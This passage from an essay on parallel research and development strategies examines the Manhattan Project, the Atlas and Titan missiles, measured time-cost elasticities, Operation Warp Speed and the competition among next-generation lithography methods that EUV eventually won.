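Even this effort did not meet the first schedule. In May 1942 the programme's scientists thought that six bombs might be ready by July 1944. By December they expected production to begin in the first half of 1945, which was nearly right. Working on several methods at once protected the project against the failure of one, but it could not remove the time needed to build and start up an enormous factory.

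The uranium and plutonium branches were, however, likely to fail for different reasons, which the previous section identified as valuable. Scientists knew uranium fairly well but found it very hard to separate, whereas plutonium was easier to separate but almost unknown. A setback with one was therefore little evidence that the other would fail.

### From competing plants to a single chain

By the spring of 1944 the uranium programme was in crisis. Neither gaseous diffusion nor electromagnetic separation had reached the enrichment the bomb required, and every original delivery date had passed. In June, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested to Groves that thermal diffusion could do a small part of the enrichment and supply its product to the other plants.

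The project had rejected thermal diffusion as a complete solution, but the physicist Philip Abelson had continued to develop it for the Navy. Groves hired an engineering firm and gave it 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant. The new plant could open quickly in part because it drew power from a station already built for gaseous diffusion. In early 1945 managers worked out the best order for the three plants, with thermal diffusion feeding gaseous diffusion, which fed electromagnetic separation. Lenfle believes that combining the methods very probably saved the uranium route.

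In 1944 the three uranium methods became complements, each making the others more valuable. Nelson's and Scherer's models don't allow for this because they treat branches as substitutes, so a branch that only half works is worth nothing, and once one branch succeeds the others have no further use.

A small change to the earlier arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Suppose each of two independent branches has a 40% chance of working fully and a 30% chance of working halfway, and two half-successes add up to a whole one. The chance that at least one branch works fully is still 64%, but there is also a 9% chance that both work halfway, which raises the chance of success to 73%. The second branch now adds 33 percentage points instead of 24. A manager who expects such combinations should also be slower to close a disappointing branch, or should at least keep its records and some of its staff.

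Lenfle explains that the three plants could be combined because they all produced the same substance at different levels of enrichment. One plant's product could serve as another's raw material, and nobody had to redesign the plants to fit together. Rival designs for one part of a lithography machine can rarely be combined this way. Two mediocre wafer stages can't be used together to get the performance of a good one, because each wafer sits on only one stage during an exposure. Engineers may be able to take the motors from one design and the sensors from another, but only if the parts fit together without a redesign.

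Someone also had to notice that two partial successes could be combined. The project restricted most scientists to their own sites, and Conant recalled in 1965 that only he and one other scientific adviser could visit them all. Lenfle therefore treats strong central management as essential. When separate companies pay for rival branches, there may be nobody with both the information to see such an opportunity and the authority to act on it.

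### The reorganisation of 1944

Los Alamos also worked on several bomb designs in parallel. It gave most of its effort to a design that its scientists considered reliable and expected to use with both uranium and plutonium. A small group worked on a second design as a backup.

In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor, which behaved differently from earlier samples made by another process. By July the scientists had concluded that the main design would never work with plutonium. The programme had a promising design for uranium but not enough uranium to use it, and it had no proven design for plutonium.

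Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks and moved most of its people to the backup design. He allowed for the possibility that the new measurements were wrong. In a letter to Groves on 18 July, he proposed stopping the old plutonium work in a way that would let the laboratory return to it at any time in the next month and lose no more than a month. The scientists settled the backup design around the end of February 1945 and tested it on 16 July, about a year after the reorganisation.

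Some learning in this parallel programme still had to happen in sequence, because the decisive measurement required plutonium from a reactor. Extra design teams in 1943 would also have lacked that measurement, so money could have helped only by getting a reactor running sooner. The backup group did save time, because the laboratory already had people who understood the problem when the main design failed. How many months it saved is unknown.

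The work after the reorganisation was slow for reasons that more parallel branches would not have removed. In *Experimenting in the Unknown*, Gillier and Lenfle (2019) studied the experiments on the backup design between 1943 and 1945. They found that scientists lacked guiding theory, adequate instruments, and an established organisation for the work. Running more experiments at once does not help if no instrument can measure the results.

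Lenfle argues from the events of 1944 that managers of parallel projects can move people between branches, combine branches and add new ones, as well as pick a winner. The Manhattan Project did the first three within a few months. His account of how the project recovered is convincing, but a single case cannot show how often such recoveries are possible.

The project's costs suggest that this flexibility is cheapest in the laboratory. Wellerstein estimates that Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of spending, while about 80% went on producing fissile material. Continuing work on a second design in the laboratory was cheap compared with building a second factory. In lithography, too, a company might be able to afford several rival designs on paper or on a laboratory bench but only one complete machine.

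### Atlas, Titan and General Schriever's objection

In the 1950s the US Air Force used a similar strategy for its first intercontinental ballistic missiles, in a programme led by General Bernard Schriever. Convair developed the first missile, Atlas, and in 1955 the Air Force hired the Martin company to develop a second, Titan, partly in case Atlas failed. It also hired different companies to develop major subsystems. Rocketdyne built the engines for Atlas and Aerojet built those for Titan, while General Electric and Avco developed rival nose cones.

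The Air Force developed duplicate subsystems in case one component ran into trouble, and a second complete missile, Titan, in case the overall design of Atlas was flawed. Atlas entered service in 1959 and Titan in 1962, so Titan did not give the Air Force a long-range missile any sooner. The Air Force turned out not to need Titan as a backup, but it did gain a second type of missile.

In a passage that Acquisition Talk quotes, Lenfle and Loch argue that the atomic bomb and the first ballistic missiles both depended on combining parallel trials with trial and error. *Using design theory to characterize various forms of breakthrough R&D projects* (Lenfle, Le Masson and Weil, 2014) contrasts the Manhattan Project with Polaris, the Navy's urgent programme to build a submarine-launched missile, whose managers concentrated on controlling the design process. An urgent, ambitious project may not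 need many parallel approaches if its designers know roughly what they have to build.

At an informal meeting in the early 1960s, Scherer recalls, General Schriever insisted that the quickest approach was also the least expensive. This contradicted the tradeoff between time and cost that Scherer and fellow economist Merton Peck had proposed in a 1962 book about weapons development.

Peck and Scherer's framework can accommodate the objection through what they called the overhead effect. A development project has to pay for managers, buildings and test sites every month, whether or not it makes progress, so finishing sooner saves money up to a point. Beyond that point, the extra staff, overlapping stages and parallel branches needed to finish sooner cost more than they save in overhead.

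Suppose that overhead costs $2 million a month, and that the development work itself costs $5 billion divided by the number of months allowed for it:

| Duration (months) | Overhead ($ million) | Development work ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 140 | 71 | 211 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 30 | 60 | 167 | 227 |
| 20 | 40 | 250 | 290 |

Schriever would be right about cutting the project from 70 months to 50, which saves $11 million. He would be wrong about further cuts, because going from 50 months to 30 costs $27 million and going from 30 to 20 costs another $63 million.

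It is unclear where Schriever's programme fell on this curve, because he ran only the fast version and could not compare its cost with that of a slower one. His objection is still useful to a toolmaker. If hundreds of engineers are waiting for a late part or a management decision, removing the wait saves both time and money, so the company should do that before paying for a second prototype.

### What a toolmaker could copy

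The government was the only customer for these weapons and set no commercial limit on the cost of each one. By August 1945 the Manhattan Project had produced four atomic devices, including the one it tested, at an average cost of $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, according to Brookings. Nearly three quarters of the money went on plants and other capital items that could support further production, so the average overstates the cost of one more bomb, but no manufacturer could charge its customers a price based on that average.

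The limit on unit cost also rules out some solutions. The government could run three imperfect enrichment methods in a chain because it needed only one set of plants. A toolmaker that combined rival subsystems in the same way would have to put all of them into every machine it sold. Its customers would have to pay for the extra parts, find space for them and lose production whenever one broke down.

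A weapon needed in small numbers also has to meet simpler requirements. The scientists at Los Alamos mainly had to show that their device exploded with enough force. A lithography machine has to print accurately for years, in many copies, at a cost per wafer that chipmakers will accept. Pursuing several approaches in parallel makes it more likely that one will work, but that one may still need years of successive improvements in speed, overlay and uptime.

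Labour and materials mattered as much as money. Conant said in 1965 that the plants could never have been built without the top priority rating, AAA, that Groves obtained, which let the project take workers and materials from other important war work. Bush warned in his December 1942 report that without top priority, delays might make the project not worth continuing during the war. About 130,000 people worked on it, or roughly one American in a thousand, by Wellerstein's estimate.

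A private company cannot order its suppliers to put other customers' work aside. If three teams at a toolmaker need precision mirrors from the same specialist, tripling the budget will not immediately triple the number of mirror makers, so the teams may end up waiting in the same queue. A state-funded programme, such as the Chinese lithography effort that commentators call a "Manhattan Project", can direct more of its country's resources, but it cannot create experienced engineers by decree.

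The US government also took on risks that would discourage a commercial supplier. Bush's report recommended that the government protect contractors against any loss, including legal claims for injury or damage. A toolmaker that wants suppliers to build factories for three rival designs would have to offer similar protection, because at least two of the factories may never receive a production order.

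Researchers also tend to study successes, which is another reason for caution. Lenfle says he chose the Manhattan Project partly because it was a major breakthrough and exemplified the power of the parallel approach. If half of all crash programmes succeed, but historians write about every success and only one failure in five, readers will see five successes for each failure.

The failed wartime bomb programmes in other countries do not correct this bias. Germany never reached industrial production, and Japan could not keep its research a high priority as shortages grew. These cases show that commitment and resources mattered, but not whether five routes were better than two. The American attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber is a more useful comparison. Between 1946 and 1961 the government spent about $1 billion on it and paid General Electric and Pratt & Whitney to develop rival engines,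 but cancelled it before any aircraft had flown on nuclear power. With either engine, the aircraft had to carry a reactor and its heavy shielding, and a second engine team could do little to remove that difficulty.

The Manhattan Project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge in 1942, but Scherer notes that it later became the preferred enrichment method of countries with less money. The decision was probably right for a project that needed results by 1945. A toolmaker that chooses among parallel designs only by which can deliver a machine first may likewise abandon the one that would have been cheapest to run in the long term.

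## Measured costs of finishing development sooner

Most development projects, like General Schriever's missile programme, happen only once and at one speed, so each gives an economist only one point on the curve of cost against time. To estimate a second point, the economist can ask the project's managers what another speed would have cost or look at other projects that ran faster or slower, but both methods can give the wrong answer.

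### Why the tradeoff is hard to measure

Comparing projects can give a misleading estimate of the cost of finishing sooner, because difficult projects are both slow and expensive. Suppose an easy factory takes 20 months to build and costs $100 million, while a hard one takes 40 months and costs $200 million. Suppose also that finishing a month sooner would add $5 million to the cost at either site. The easy factory takes 20 months less and costs $100 million less, so an economist who compares the two might conclude that finishing a month sooner saves $5 million instead of adding $5 million.

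Statisticians can correct for this if they can measure difficulty. A factory's size and location indicate some of the difficulty of building it. For a new kind of machine, even the engineers may not know how hard the job is until they have finished it.

The product can also change during development. Marshall and Meckling (1962), in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, point out that cost, time and performance trade off against each other. A team can finish early by spending more or by delivering less, so a lithography machine that ships a year ahead of schedule with half the planned throughput provides little evidence of what it costs to finish sooner. Defence analysts have tried to account for this by modelling cost, schedule and performance together, mainly for airframes and turbine engines.

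Marshall and Meckling, who worked at RAND, describe large changes from the original plan. A guidance system that should have weighed a few hundred pounds ends up weighing a ton, and a programme that planned for 15 test articles needs 45. Because the original plan is never carried out, nobody finds out what it would have cost. For 22 major items of military equipment, the latest estimate of the production cost per unit was on average 6.5 times the earliest. Adjusting for inflation and the number of units built reduced this to 3.2 on one measure and 2.4 on another.

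These are production costs, not development costs, but they show that the first estimate is a poor baseline. If a crash programme costs twice what its sponsors expected, the extra cost may come from haste, or it may be an ordinary overrun that a slower programme would also have had.

### Asking the managers

Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, led the best-known attempt to get around these problems. *The Anatomy of the Product-Innovation Process* (Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues, 1971) examines how far a company can shorten the time to market by spending more, and gives a time-cost curve for each of 29 product innovations. Each curve describes a single project, which avoids comparing easy projects with hard ones. But each innovation had happened only once, so the curves depended on managers' estimates of what would have happened at other speeds.

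In a companion chapter, *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971) examined why some curves were steeper than others, how much companies overlapped the stages of each project, and how this overlap related to the project's costs. They then used the managers' figures to calculate how long each project should have taken to maximize expected profit, and compared that with how long it did take.

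Lee (2023), in *The Effect of Market-Entry Timing on a Firm's Speed and Cost*, reports an average time-cost elasticity of 1.75, meaning that cutting a project's duration by 1% raised its cost by 1.75%. A 1989 literature review, *The time-cost tradeoff in Research and Development*, gives a typical increase of 1% to 2%. It also reports that the evidence supports the prediction by theorists such as Scherer that each further cut in duration costs more than the last.

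Multiplying the elasticity by a project's average monthly spending gives the cost of finishing one month sooner. A $1 billion programme that lasts five years spends an average of about $17 million a month. At an elasticity of 1.75, finishing a month early adds about $29 million to the total cost.

In some projects, cost appears to rise much more steeply as development time is cut. Lee attributes to Mansfield an estimated elasticity of 4.3 for the electrical and instruments industry, and repeats a calculation based on it that finishing Intel's 386 microprocessor two weeks sooner would have cost $8.6 million more. This implies that Intel was spending an average of about $1 million a week. At the same elasticity, the first month saved in the $1 billion programme would cost about $72 million.

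Whether such prices are worth paying depends on what a delay costs. Lee cites a 1989 estimate that each day of delay in launching a $10,000 car loses $1 million in profit, or about $30 million a month. With losses at that rate, a carmaker running the $1 billion programme would roughly break even on the first month saved if the elasticity were 1.75, but would do better to keep to its original schedule if it were 4.3.

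The managers' estimates may be unreliable. In *Estimating Social and Private Returns from Innovations*, Mansfield (1996) revisited the accuracy of company forecasts and found large errors and biases. At one maker of prescription drugs, more than 80% of development projects exceeded both their original cost and time estimates. He thought this was partly because people who want a project approved have to persuade others to support it.

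If a manager underestimates the cost by half at every speed, the elasticity is unaffected, because the percentage difference in cost between a fast version and a slow one stays the same. The elasticity is wrong only if the manager misjudges the percentage by which speed would have raised the cost. That could easily happen, for instance if he counts the overtime but forgets the work engineers would have had to redo. Managers also probably know more about a 5% cut in development time, which they may have considered during the project, than about a 50% cut that nobody proposed.

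David Teece's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977) estimated time-cost curves for 20 projects in which companies set up manufacturing plants abroad with American technology. The elasticities were higher for large projects, larger firms, and technology that nobody had yet used commercially. A company developing a new generation of lithography machine would usually meet all three conditions, so an elasticity of 1.75 may be too low for it. But 20 projects are a small sample for separating three influences, especially as large firms tend to run large projects.

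### Firms that were both faster and cheaper

In the 1980s, many Americans believed that Japanese companies developed products faster than their American rivals. Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, tested this by asking 50 Japanese and 75 US firms about the time and cost of innovations, from the start of applied research to the first sale. The table shows how much more time and money American firms needed than Japanese ones, on average (a minus sign means that they needed less):

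| Industry | Extra time, by US firms' estimates | Extra time, by Japanese firms' estimates | Extra cost, by US firms' estimates | Extra cost, by Japanese firms' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 4% | −4% | 2% | 14% |
| Machinery | 17% | 23% | 21% | 28% |
| Electrical | 3% | 42% | 4% | 32% |
| Instruments | 0% | 38% | 23% | 40% |
| All six industries | 6% | 18% | 10% | 23% |

Firms in the two countries agreed about machinery but gave very different answers about electrical equipment and instruments. Firms knew their own times and costs fairly precisely, but Mansfield notes that they sometimes had to rely on senior executives' judgement for those of their rivals. A second sample, of 30 matched pairs of firms, avoids this problem. He collected it to see if the differences between the countries depended on whether a product used the firm's own technology or someone else's.

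In the second sample, Japanese firms had an advantage over American firms only when a product used technology from outside the company. Japanese firms developed such products in about 25% less time, and for about 50% less money, than products based on their own technology. American firms took almost as long and spent almost as much on products based on outside technology as on products based on their own. Mansfield found no significant difference between the two countries in the average time or cost of developing products from internal technology.

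Many of the products based on outside technology imitated existing ones. Japanese firms tended to modify the imitated product and make it much cheaper to produce, while American firms spent heavily on positioning it in the market. Across a larger sample of 50 matched pairs, Japanese firms put 44% of their innovation spending into tooling, equipment and factories, compared with 23% for American firms. They put 8% into preparing the market, compared with 17%. Prototypes and pilot plants took 16% in Japan and 17% in the United States, so the Japanese firms did not develop products faster by spending an unusually large share on prototypes.

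Mansfield accepts that Japanese firms' overlapping of stages may have contributed to their speed, along with their subcontractor networks and better communication between departments. But if they overlapped stages as a general habit, they should also have been faster with their own technology, and they were not. The data therefore only weakly support overlap as the main cause.

A time-cost curve describes the choices open to one company, but Mansfield compared companies that may have had different curves, so a manager cannot use these results to work out what it costs to speed up a project. A slow company that learns to organise its work like a fast one can save both time and money, but it then has to pay for any further speed. The results also suggest that a firm copying an existing machine can save more time than the firm that invented it.

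### When delay also wastes money

Oil and gas companies build many similar plants, which gives economists a much larger sample. In *Time Compression (Dis)Economies*, Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) estimated elasticities for 459 of the industry's investment projects worldwide between 1997 and 2010. The elasticity was negative in about 88% of them, meaning that a faster project would have been cheaper. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. In the other 12%, speed would have cost extra, as Mansfield's managers described.

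The result fits Schriever's claim that the quickest approach was also the least expensive. The overhead effect could explain it, since a company still pays wages and rent while it waits for a permit or a pump. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida interpret the negative elasticities as signs of such inefficiencies. They conclude that speed costs extra in fewer projects than earlier researchers had assumed, but not that it is always free.

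One would also expect this result if the statistics failed to remove all the differences in difficulty. A plant on unstable ground or in a country at war takes longer and costs more. If the model doesn't fully account for this, fast projects will seem more efficient than they were, because their conditions were easier. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida found that larger firms and those with more management experience and research spending used time more efficiently. That supports their interpretation, because skilled managers should be better at avoiding waste. They found the same for projects in richer and more politically stable countries, which could reflect either less waste or easier work.

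Lee found the opposite relation in a branch of the same industry. Among plants for liquefying natural gas between 1996 and 2007, those built faster tended to cost more. Companies that entered the market late built faster than early entrants and paid more for their plants. Lee argues that late entrants had more to gain from opening sooner because they knew more about demand, and that they had learned from early entrants how to build quickly. Cost also rose less steeply for late entrants than for early ones as building time fell.

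Lee's statistical method corrects for companies choosing when to enter the market, but it does not by itself remove differences in difficulty between plants. Difficult plants are slow and expensive to build, which would tend to hide a tradeoff between speed and cost rather than create one, so this bias cannot easily explain Lee's result. A more likely weakness is that companies in a boom both hurry and pay more for steel and labour, which would make speed look more expensive than it is.

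Both findings can be true, because a badly run project can save money by removing delays, while a well-run one has to pay for extra speed. Before applying either result, a toolmaker therefore needs to know how much of its schedule is spent waiting. Neither study provides much evidence about how long it takes to solve a new technical problem, because engineers already know how to build a gas plant.

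### What kind of speed the studies measure

People often cite these figures as evidence about parallel development. None of the studies isolates it:

| Study | What it compares | How the projects saved time |
|---|---|---|
| Mansfield and colleagues | One project at several speeds, as estimated by its managers | Any method; the study examines overlap separately |
| *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* | Different speeds for setting up each of 20 plants | Any method |
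| *The Speed and Cost of Industrial Innovation*, Mansfield's fuller account of the Japanese comparison | About 200 Japanese and American firms | Better use of outside technology, possibly helped by overlap |
| Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida | 459 oil and gas projects | Quicker completion of a single facility |
| Lee | Plants for liquefying natural gas | Quicker construction of a single plant |

A company building a gas plant saves time by using more workers, running longer shifts, ordering earlier and reducing delays, rather than by building three plants and keeping the best. The managers in the 1971 study may have had parallel branches in mind for some of their faster versions, but an overall elasticity cannot show how much of the extra money they would have spent on those branches.

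For parallel branches, we still have to rely on models such as Nelson's fighter aircraft model, whose results can be put in the same units. Going from three prototypes to four raises the expected cost by 6% and cuts the expected time by 6%, an elasticity of about 1.1. Going from four to five gives an elasticity of about 2. These values are close to the measured ones only by coincidence, because Nelson invented the prices used to calculate them.

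### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's programme to develop and manufacture Covid-19 vaccines, used parallel branches and overlap together. The government announced it in May 2020 and had raised its budget to about $18 billion by October. Its main portfolio had six vaccines, two for each of three technologies:

- Moderna and Pfizer, with its German partner BioNTech, used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for making a viral protein.
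- AstraZeneca and Janssen used a harmless virus to deliver similar instructions.
- Novavax and Sanofi, which worked with GSK, injected the protein itself.

Choosing two vaccines for each of three technologies protected the programme against both a mistake by one company and the failure of a whole technology. US regulators authorised the two messenger RNA vaccines a week apart in December 2020, Janssen's in February 2021 and Novavax's in July 2022. They never authorised the AstraZeneca or Sanofi vaccines. A government that had backed only the protein vaccines, which used the most familiar technology, would have waited about a year and a half longer for a vaccine.

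Pfizer finished first without taking government money for development. The government had ordered 100 million doses for $1.95 billion, to be paid only if the vaccine succeeded. Because Pfizer carried the risk, the failure of this part of the parallel strategy would have cost the government very little. A toolmaker's customers could similarly promise to buy a machine that meets their specification, though the toolmaker would need enough money to survive a failure.

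The overlap came from manufacturing. Companies normally wait for good trial results before they pay for large-scale production, but the government paid for factories and doses while the trials were still running, even though the doses would have been worthless if the vaccine had failed. Moderna's main trial began in late July 2020 and gave its first results in mid-November. A manufacturer that started preparing its factory when the trial began, instead of waiting for those results, would have saved more than three and a half months. This estimate is rough because some preparations started earlier and production still took time to grow.

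Money could not shorten every step. Volunteers needed two doses three or four weeks apart, and regulators wanted at least half of them to have two months of follow-up after the second. Together, these requirements took about three months. The trials also had to continue until enough volunteers had caught the disease. Recruiting tens of thousands of people shortened this period, but part of the reduction came from the severe outbreak that autumn rather than from spending.

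Manufacturing was also slower than planned. An early aim was to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021, but by the end of that month the companies had released about 64 million. Scientists had worked on messenger RNA and related coronaviruses for years before the programme began, so the eleven months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to first authorisation understate how long the vaccines took to develop.

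The programme provides no estimate of elasticity, because there was no slower version to compare it with. It is good evidence that parallel branches and early factories can work together when each month of delay is extremely costly. It is weaker evidence for lithography, because each branch there could require a new machine, while the new vaccines were made with largely known equipment.

### What it would cost to halve a programme's duration

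Suppose a development programme would cost $1 billion at its planned speed, and its sponsor wants it finished in half the time. An elasticity gives the percentage rise in cost from a 1% cut in the schedule, so estimating the cost of a 50% cut requires an assumption about larger cuts. The simplest is that each 1% removed from the original schedule adds the same amount to the cost. At an elasticity of 1.75, halving the schedule would then raise the cost by 50 × 1.75%, or 87.5%, to $1.875 billion.

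Another assumption is that the elasticity stays constant, so each 1% cut in duration raises the current cost by 1.75%. Halving the duration then multiplies the cost by 2^1.75, or about 3.4.

Both assumptions allow a project to become as short as the sponsor likes, provided he pays enough. A more realistic curve has a minimum duration. One formula for such a curve is

C = V × exp[φ ÷ (t/α − 1)]

where C is the cost, t is the duration, and α is the shortest possible duration. V is the cost that the project approaches if it has unlimited time, and φ sets how steeply the cost rises as t approaches α. If the shortest possible duration is a third of the planned one, φ has to be 2.33 for the curve to start with an elasticity of 1.75. The table shows the cost of halving the duration under all three assumptions, for that elasticity and for the 4.3 that Lee reports:

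| How the curve continues | Cost if the elasticity starts at 1.75 | Cost if the elasticity starts at 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $1.9 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Constant elasticity | $3.4 billion | $20 billion |
| Minimum duration of one third of the plan | $33 billion | $5.4 trillion |

All three curves show about the same cost for saving the first 1% of development time, but after that their costs differ by a factor of 17 or more. The last figure means only that no sponsor could afford to shorten development that much. No amount of money can halve the planned duration if the shortest possible duration is more than half of it. This was true of Nelson's fighter aircraft, for which extra prototypes could never save more than 31% of the time.

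The methods for saving time also change as the cuts get larger. A toolmaker might save the first month by approving overtime and the next few by ordering parts before it has finished testing. To cut a four-year schedule to two, it might need a second team of optical engineers and a supplier willing to build another mirror factory. An elasticity measured on overtime can't be used to estimate the price of that factory or how long it would take to build. A sponsor who wants to halve a schedule has to list the steps that would change and get a price and a delivery date for each.

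## The competition to succeed conventional optical lithography

In the mid-1990s the semiconductor industry's roadmap, a shared forecast of what future chips would require, called for a new kind of lithography in mass production by 2005. Many engineers doubted that machines focusing ultraviolet light through lenses could print features much smaller than 100 nanometres. Companies and governments in the United States, Japan and Europe therefore developed several possible replacements in parallel, known as next-generation lithography (NGL).

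Each method had its own corporate backers, and nobody directed the whole effort as General Groves had directed the Manhattan Project. SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers, could hold meetings and votes but could not end work on any method. In November 1997 it brought the rival groups together in Colorado Springs. According to Semiconductor Digest's *Sematech litho meeting* (1998), some participants had hoped to cut the five leading options to two or three, but companies and consortia intended to pursue at least four for another two years.

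### The contenders

**Proximity X-ray lithography** was the most developed option in 1997. A particle accelerator called a storage ring produces X-rays with a wavelength of about 1 nanometre, which cast the shadow of a mask onto a wafer a few micrometres behind it. IBM and the Japanese telephone company NTT led the early work, and Mitsubishi and Canon also backed it. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for some of the research.

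The main obstacle was the mask. There is no lens to shrink the image, so the features on the mask have to be as small as those on the chip, and every error reaches the wafer at full size. In *Marching of the microlithography horses* (2007), Burn Lin, an engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, estimated that with masks of equal quality, line widths vary by about 17% if the mask is full size and by 9% if it is four times larger than the image. The narrow gap between mask and wafer also leaves no room for a pellicle, the thin cover that keeps dust off a mask.

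Smaller features required an even narrower gap between the mask and the wafer. Researchers at MIT found that a 50-nanometre feature needs a gap of less than about 4 micrometres, and a 25-nanometre feature a gap of 1 micrometre, so halving the feature size cuts the gap to a quarter. The mask is a fragile membrane that must not touch the wafer. IBM and NTT eventually decided that they could not solve the problems of making the masks.

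**Electron projection** sends a broad beam of electrons through a membrane mask, and magnetic lenses shrink the image and focus it on the wafer. In SCALPEL, the version developed at Bell Laboratories (by then part of Lucent), the mask scattered electrons instead of absorbing them, which was meant to keep the mask from heating up and distorting. ASML and the American equipment maker Applied Materials formed a joint venture, eLith, to turn SCALPEL into a product. Nikon developed its own version, and IBM also worked on the method.

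Electrons repel each other, so a beam strong enough to expose a wafer quickly blurs the image. Neither SCALPEL nor Nikon's machine became fast enough for a chip factory.

**Ion projection**, which Siemens supported, uses ions (charged atoms) instead of electrons. Ions expose resist very efficiently, and in 1997 a SEMATECH speaker described ion beams as the only candidate that did so economically. But the mask is a stencil, so the middle of a ring-shaped opening would fall out, and some layers therefore need two complementary masks. Reliable ion sources were also large and expensive, and the beam current limited the speed. Infineon, formerly Siemens's chip business, joined the EUV consortium in 2000.

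**EUV lithography** differs from proximity X-ray lithography mainly because its mirrors can shrink the image, so the mask pattern can be four times as large as the printed one. Its developers called it soft X-ray projection lithography until 1993, when they renamed it, partly to distance it from proximity X-ray, which was in trouble. Intel became EUV's main backer.

In 2000, American national laboratories announced a prototype that could print 70-nanometre features. Diefendorff (2000) reports in *Extreme Lithography* that its laser of about 1,700 watts produced about 10 watts of usable EUV light, of which about 1 watt reached the mask. The programme's director estimated that the source had to become ten times more powerful to print 80 wafers an hour. The masks also had too many defects. The coating process alone added about 0.011 per square centimetre, or 1.5 across the patterned area, while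 the target for defects of all kinds was under 0.003, or 0.4 per mask. These problems delayed EUV for years.

**Light of 157 nanometres** was the cautious choice, because it still used lenses and needed only a new laser and new materials. In 2000 most of the industry expected to use it for the next two generations of chips, starting around 2003. Ordinary lens glass absorbs this light, so the lenses had to be made of calcium fluoride crystal, which cost $10,000 a kilogram. Some machines for 193-nanometre light already needed up to 50 kilograms of it, worth $500,000. In 2001 physicists found that the crystal bends 157-nanometre light differently depending on the light's polarisation, which blurs the image. Lens designers could partly compensate, but that took time, and Intel dropped the method from its plans in 2003.

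The fifth option at Colorado Springs was to draw patterns directly on each wafer with many electron beams. This needed no mask, but it was the most expensive candidate, at more than $160 for each layer of a chip. The cheapest candidate, ion projection, cost $50, while conventional lithography cost less than $25.

### How the rankings moved

Experts changed their minds about these methods almost as often as the leaders of the Manhattan Project had changed theirs about uranium:

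| Date | Who judged | Favourite | Position of EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | SEMATECH task force | X-ray, electron projection and ion projection | Fourth |
| November 1997 | Informal poll at Colorado Springs | SCALPEL | Not reported |
| December 1998 | Vote at a SEMATECH meeting | EUV | First |
| June 1999 | Published cost model | X-ray | Needs higher throughput to compete |
| June 2000 | Diefendorff | EUV, with strong support for electron projection | First |
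| 2005 | Several researchers | None | "Headed for failure" |

VerWey reports that EUV was in fourth place, while Diefendorff describes it as the candidate that SEMATECH considered least likely of five. Either way, EUV rose to first place within about a year, in a vote attended by some 110 representatives. SCALPEL came second, according to M. C. Nagel in a published debate on EUV and electron projection, *As the "next-generation" lithography (NGL) system, is extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUVL)…*.

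The physics had not changed much in that year, but EUV had more money behind it. Intel, AMD and Motorola, all members of SEMATECH, had set up a well-funded EUV programme in 1997. In a vote like this, members are partly predicting which method will succeed and partly announcing what they intend to buy. The vote can also help make the prediction come true, because suppliers of masks and resist prefer to work on the method they expect to win. EUV's eventual success is therefore weaker evidence of the voters' foresight than it seems. VerWey thinks that ASML's entry into the American programme in 1999 further increased enthusiasm for EUV at the expense of the other methods.

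*Cost analysis on the next-generation lithography technology* (Gomei, 1999) reached a different conclusion because it compared equipment, throughput, resist and mask costs. It found X-ray lithography cheapest if several machines shared one storage ring. A chipmaker would have had to build a factory around the ring and keep all of those machines busy. The cost model also assumed that somebody could make good enough masks, and the difficulty of making them ended the method.

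Reviewers had been just as wrong about EUV a decade earlier. In 1986 researchers at Bell Laboratories proposed a version of it to the US government, whose reviewers replied that silicon chips would never need features of 0.1 micrometres. An early ranking can help decide which experiment to fund next, but this record suggests it is a poor reason to drop the lower-ranked technologies. Dropping the bottom half of the list in 1997 would have eliminated EUV, the eventual winner.

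### Who paid and who left

DARPA ran an advanced lithography programme from 1991 to 2005 and estimated that it had spent $1 billion, or about $71 million a year. In 1992 Intel's chief executive approved $200 million for in-house EUV research. Two years later the US Department of Energy began a national EUV programme in its laboratories, but budget cuts soon ended it. Intel then paid to keep the researchers together until it could arrange a larger effort.

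Intel set up EUV LLC with AMD and Motorola in 1997. Its members committed $250 million and paid all the EUV costs of the Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Lawrence Berkeley national laboratories. In return they got the rights to the inventions, royalties on machines that used them, and the first chance to buy those machines. Diefendorff thought early access to the laboratories' knowledge might give them a two-year lead over the rest of the industry. Micron and Infineon joined in 2000 and IBM in 2001, although IBM also kept working on electron projection.

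Two other EUV programmes started in 1998. Japan's followed a nine-year plan within ASET, a consortium that included ten chipmakers and two equipment makers. ASML led the European programme, EUCLIDES, with Zeiss and the British firm Oxford Instruments. The Japanese government and the European Commission funded their respective programmes directly. The European programme was fairly small compared with the other two.

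All three programmes worked on EUV, so running them in parallel gave no protection against a basic flaw in the method. They could still try different mirrors, coatings and light sources, and from 1999 they compared results at an annual workshop. The US government limited this exchange by stopping EUV LLC from licensing its technology to Japanese lithography companies, but allowed ASML to join after the company promised to build an American factory and buy 55% of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers. The former head of EUV LLC later wrote that excluding the Japanese firms had prevented strong competition in EUV machines.

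The toolmakers left the other methods one at a time:

| Year | Company | What it gave up | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Canon | X-ray | Moved its effort to EUV |
| 2001 | ASML | Electron projection | Low throughput, and EUV could serve more chip generations |
| 2005 | Nikon | Electron projection | Throughput could not compete with EUV |
| 2009 | Canon | EUV | Continuing technical difficulties |
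| 2011 | Nikon | EUV | Rising development cost |

Canon announced its decision in late 2000 and argued that its X-ray research would give it a head start in EUV. Nikon had worked on electron projection and EUV at the same time. By 2003 observers described Japan's EUV programme as an attempt to catch up. ASML, which had chosen EUV over electron projection two years before, became the only company still developing EUV machines.

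### The method missing from the list

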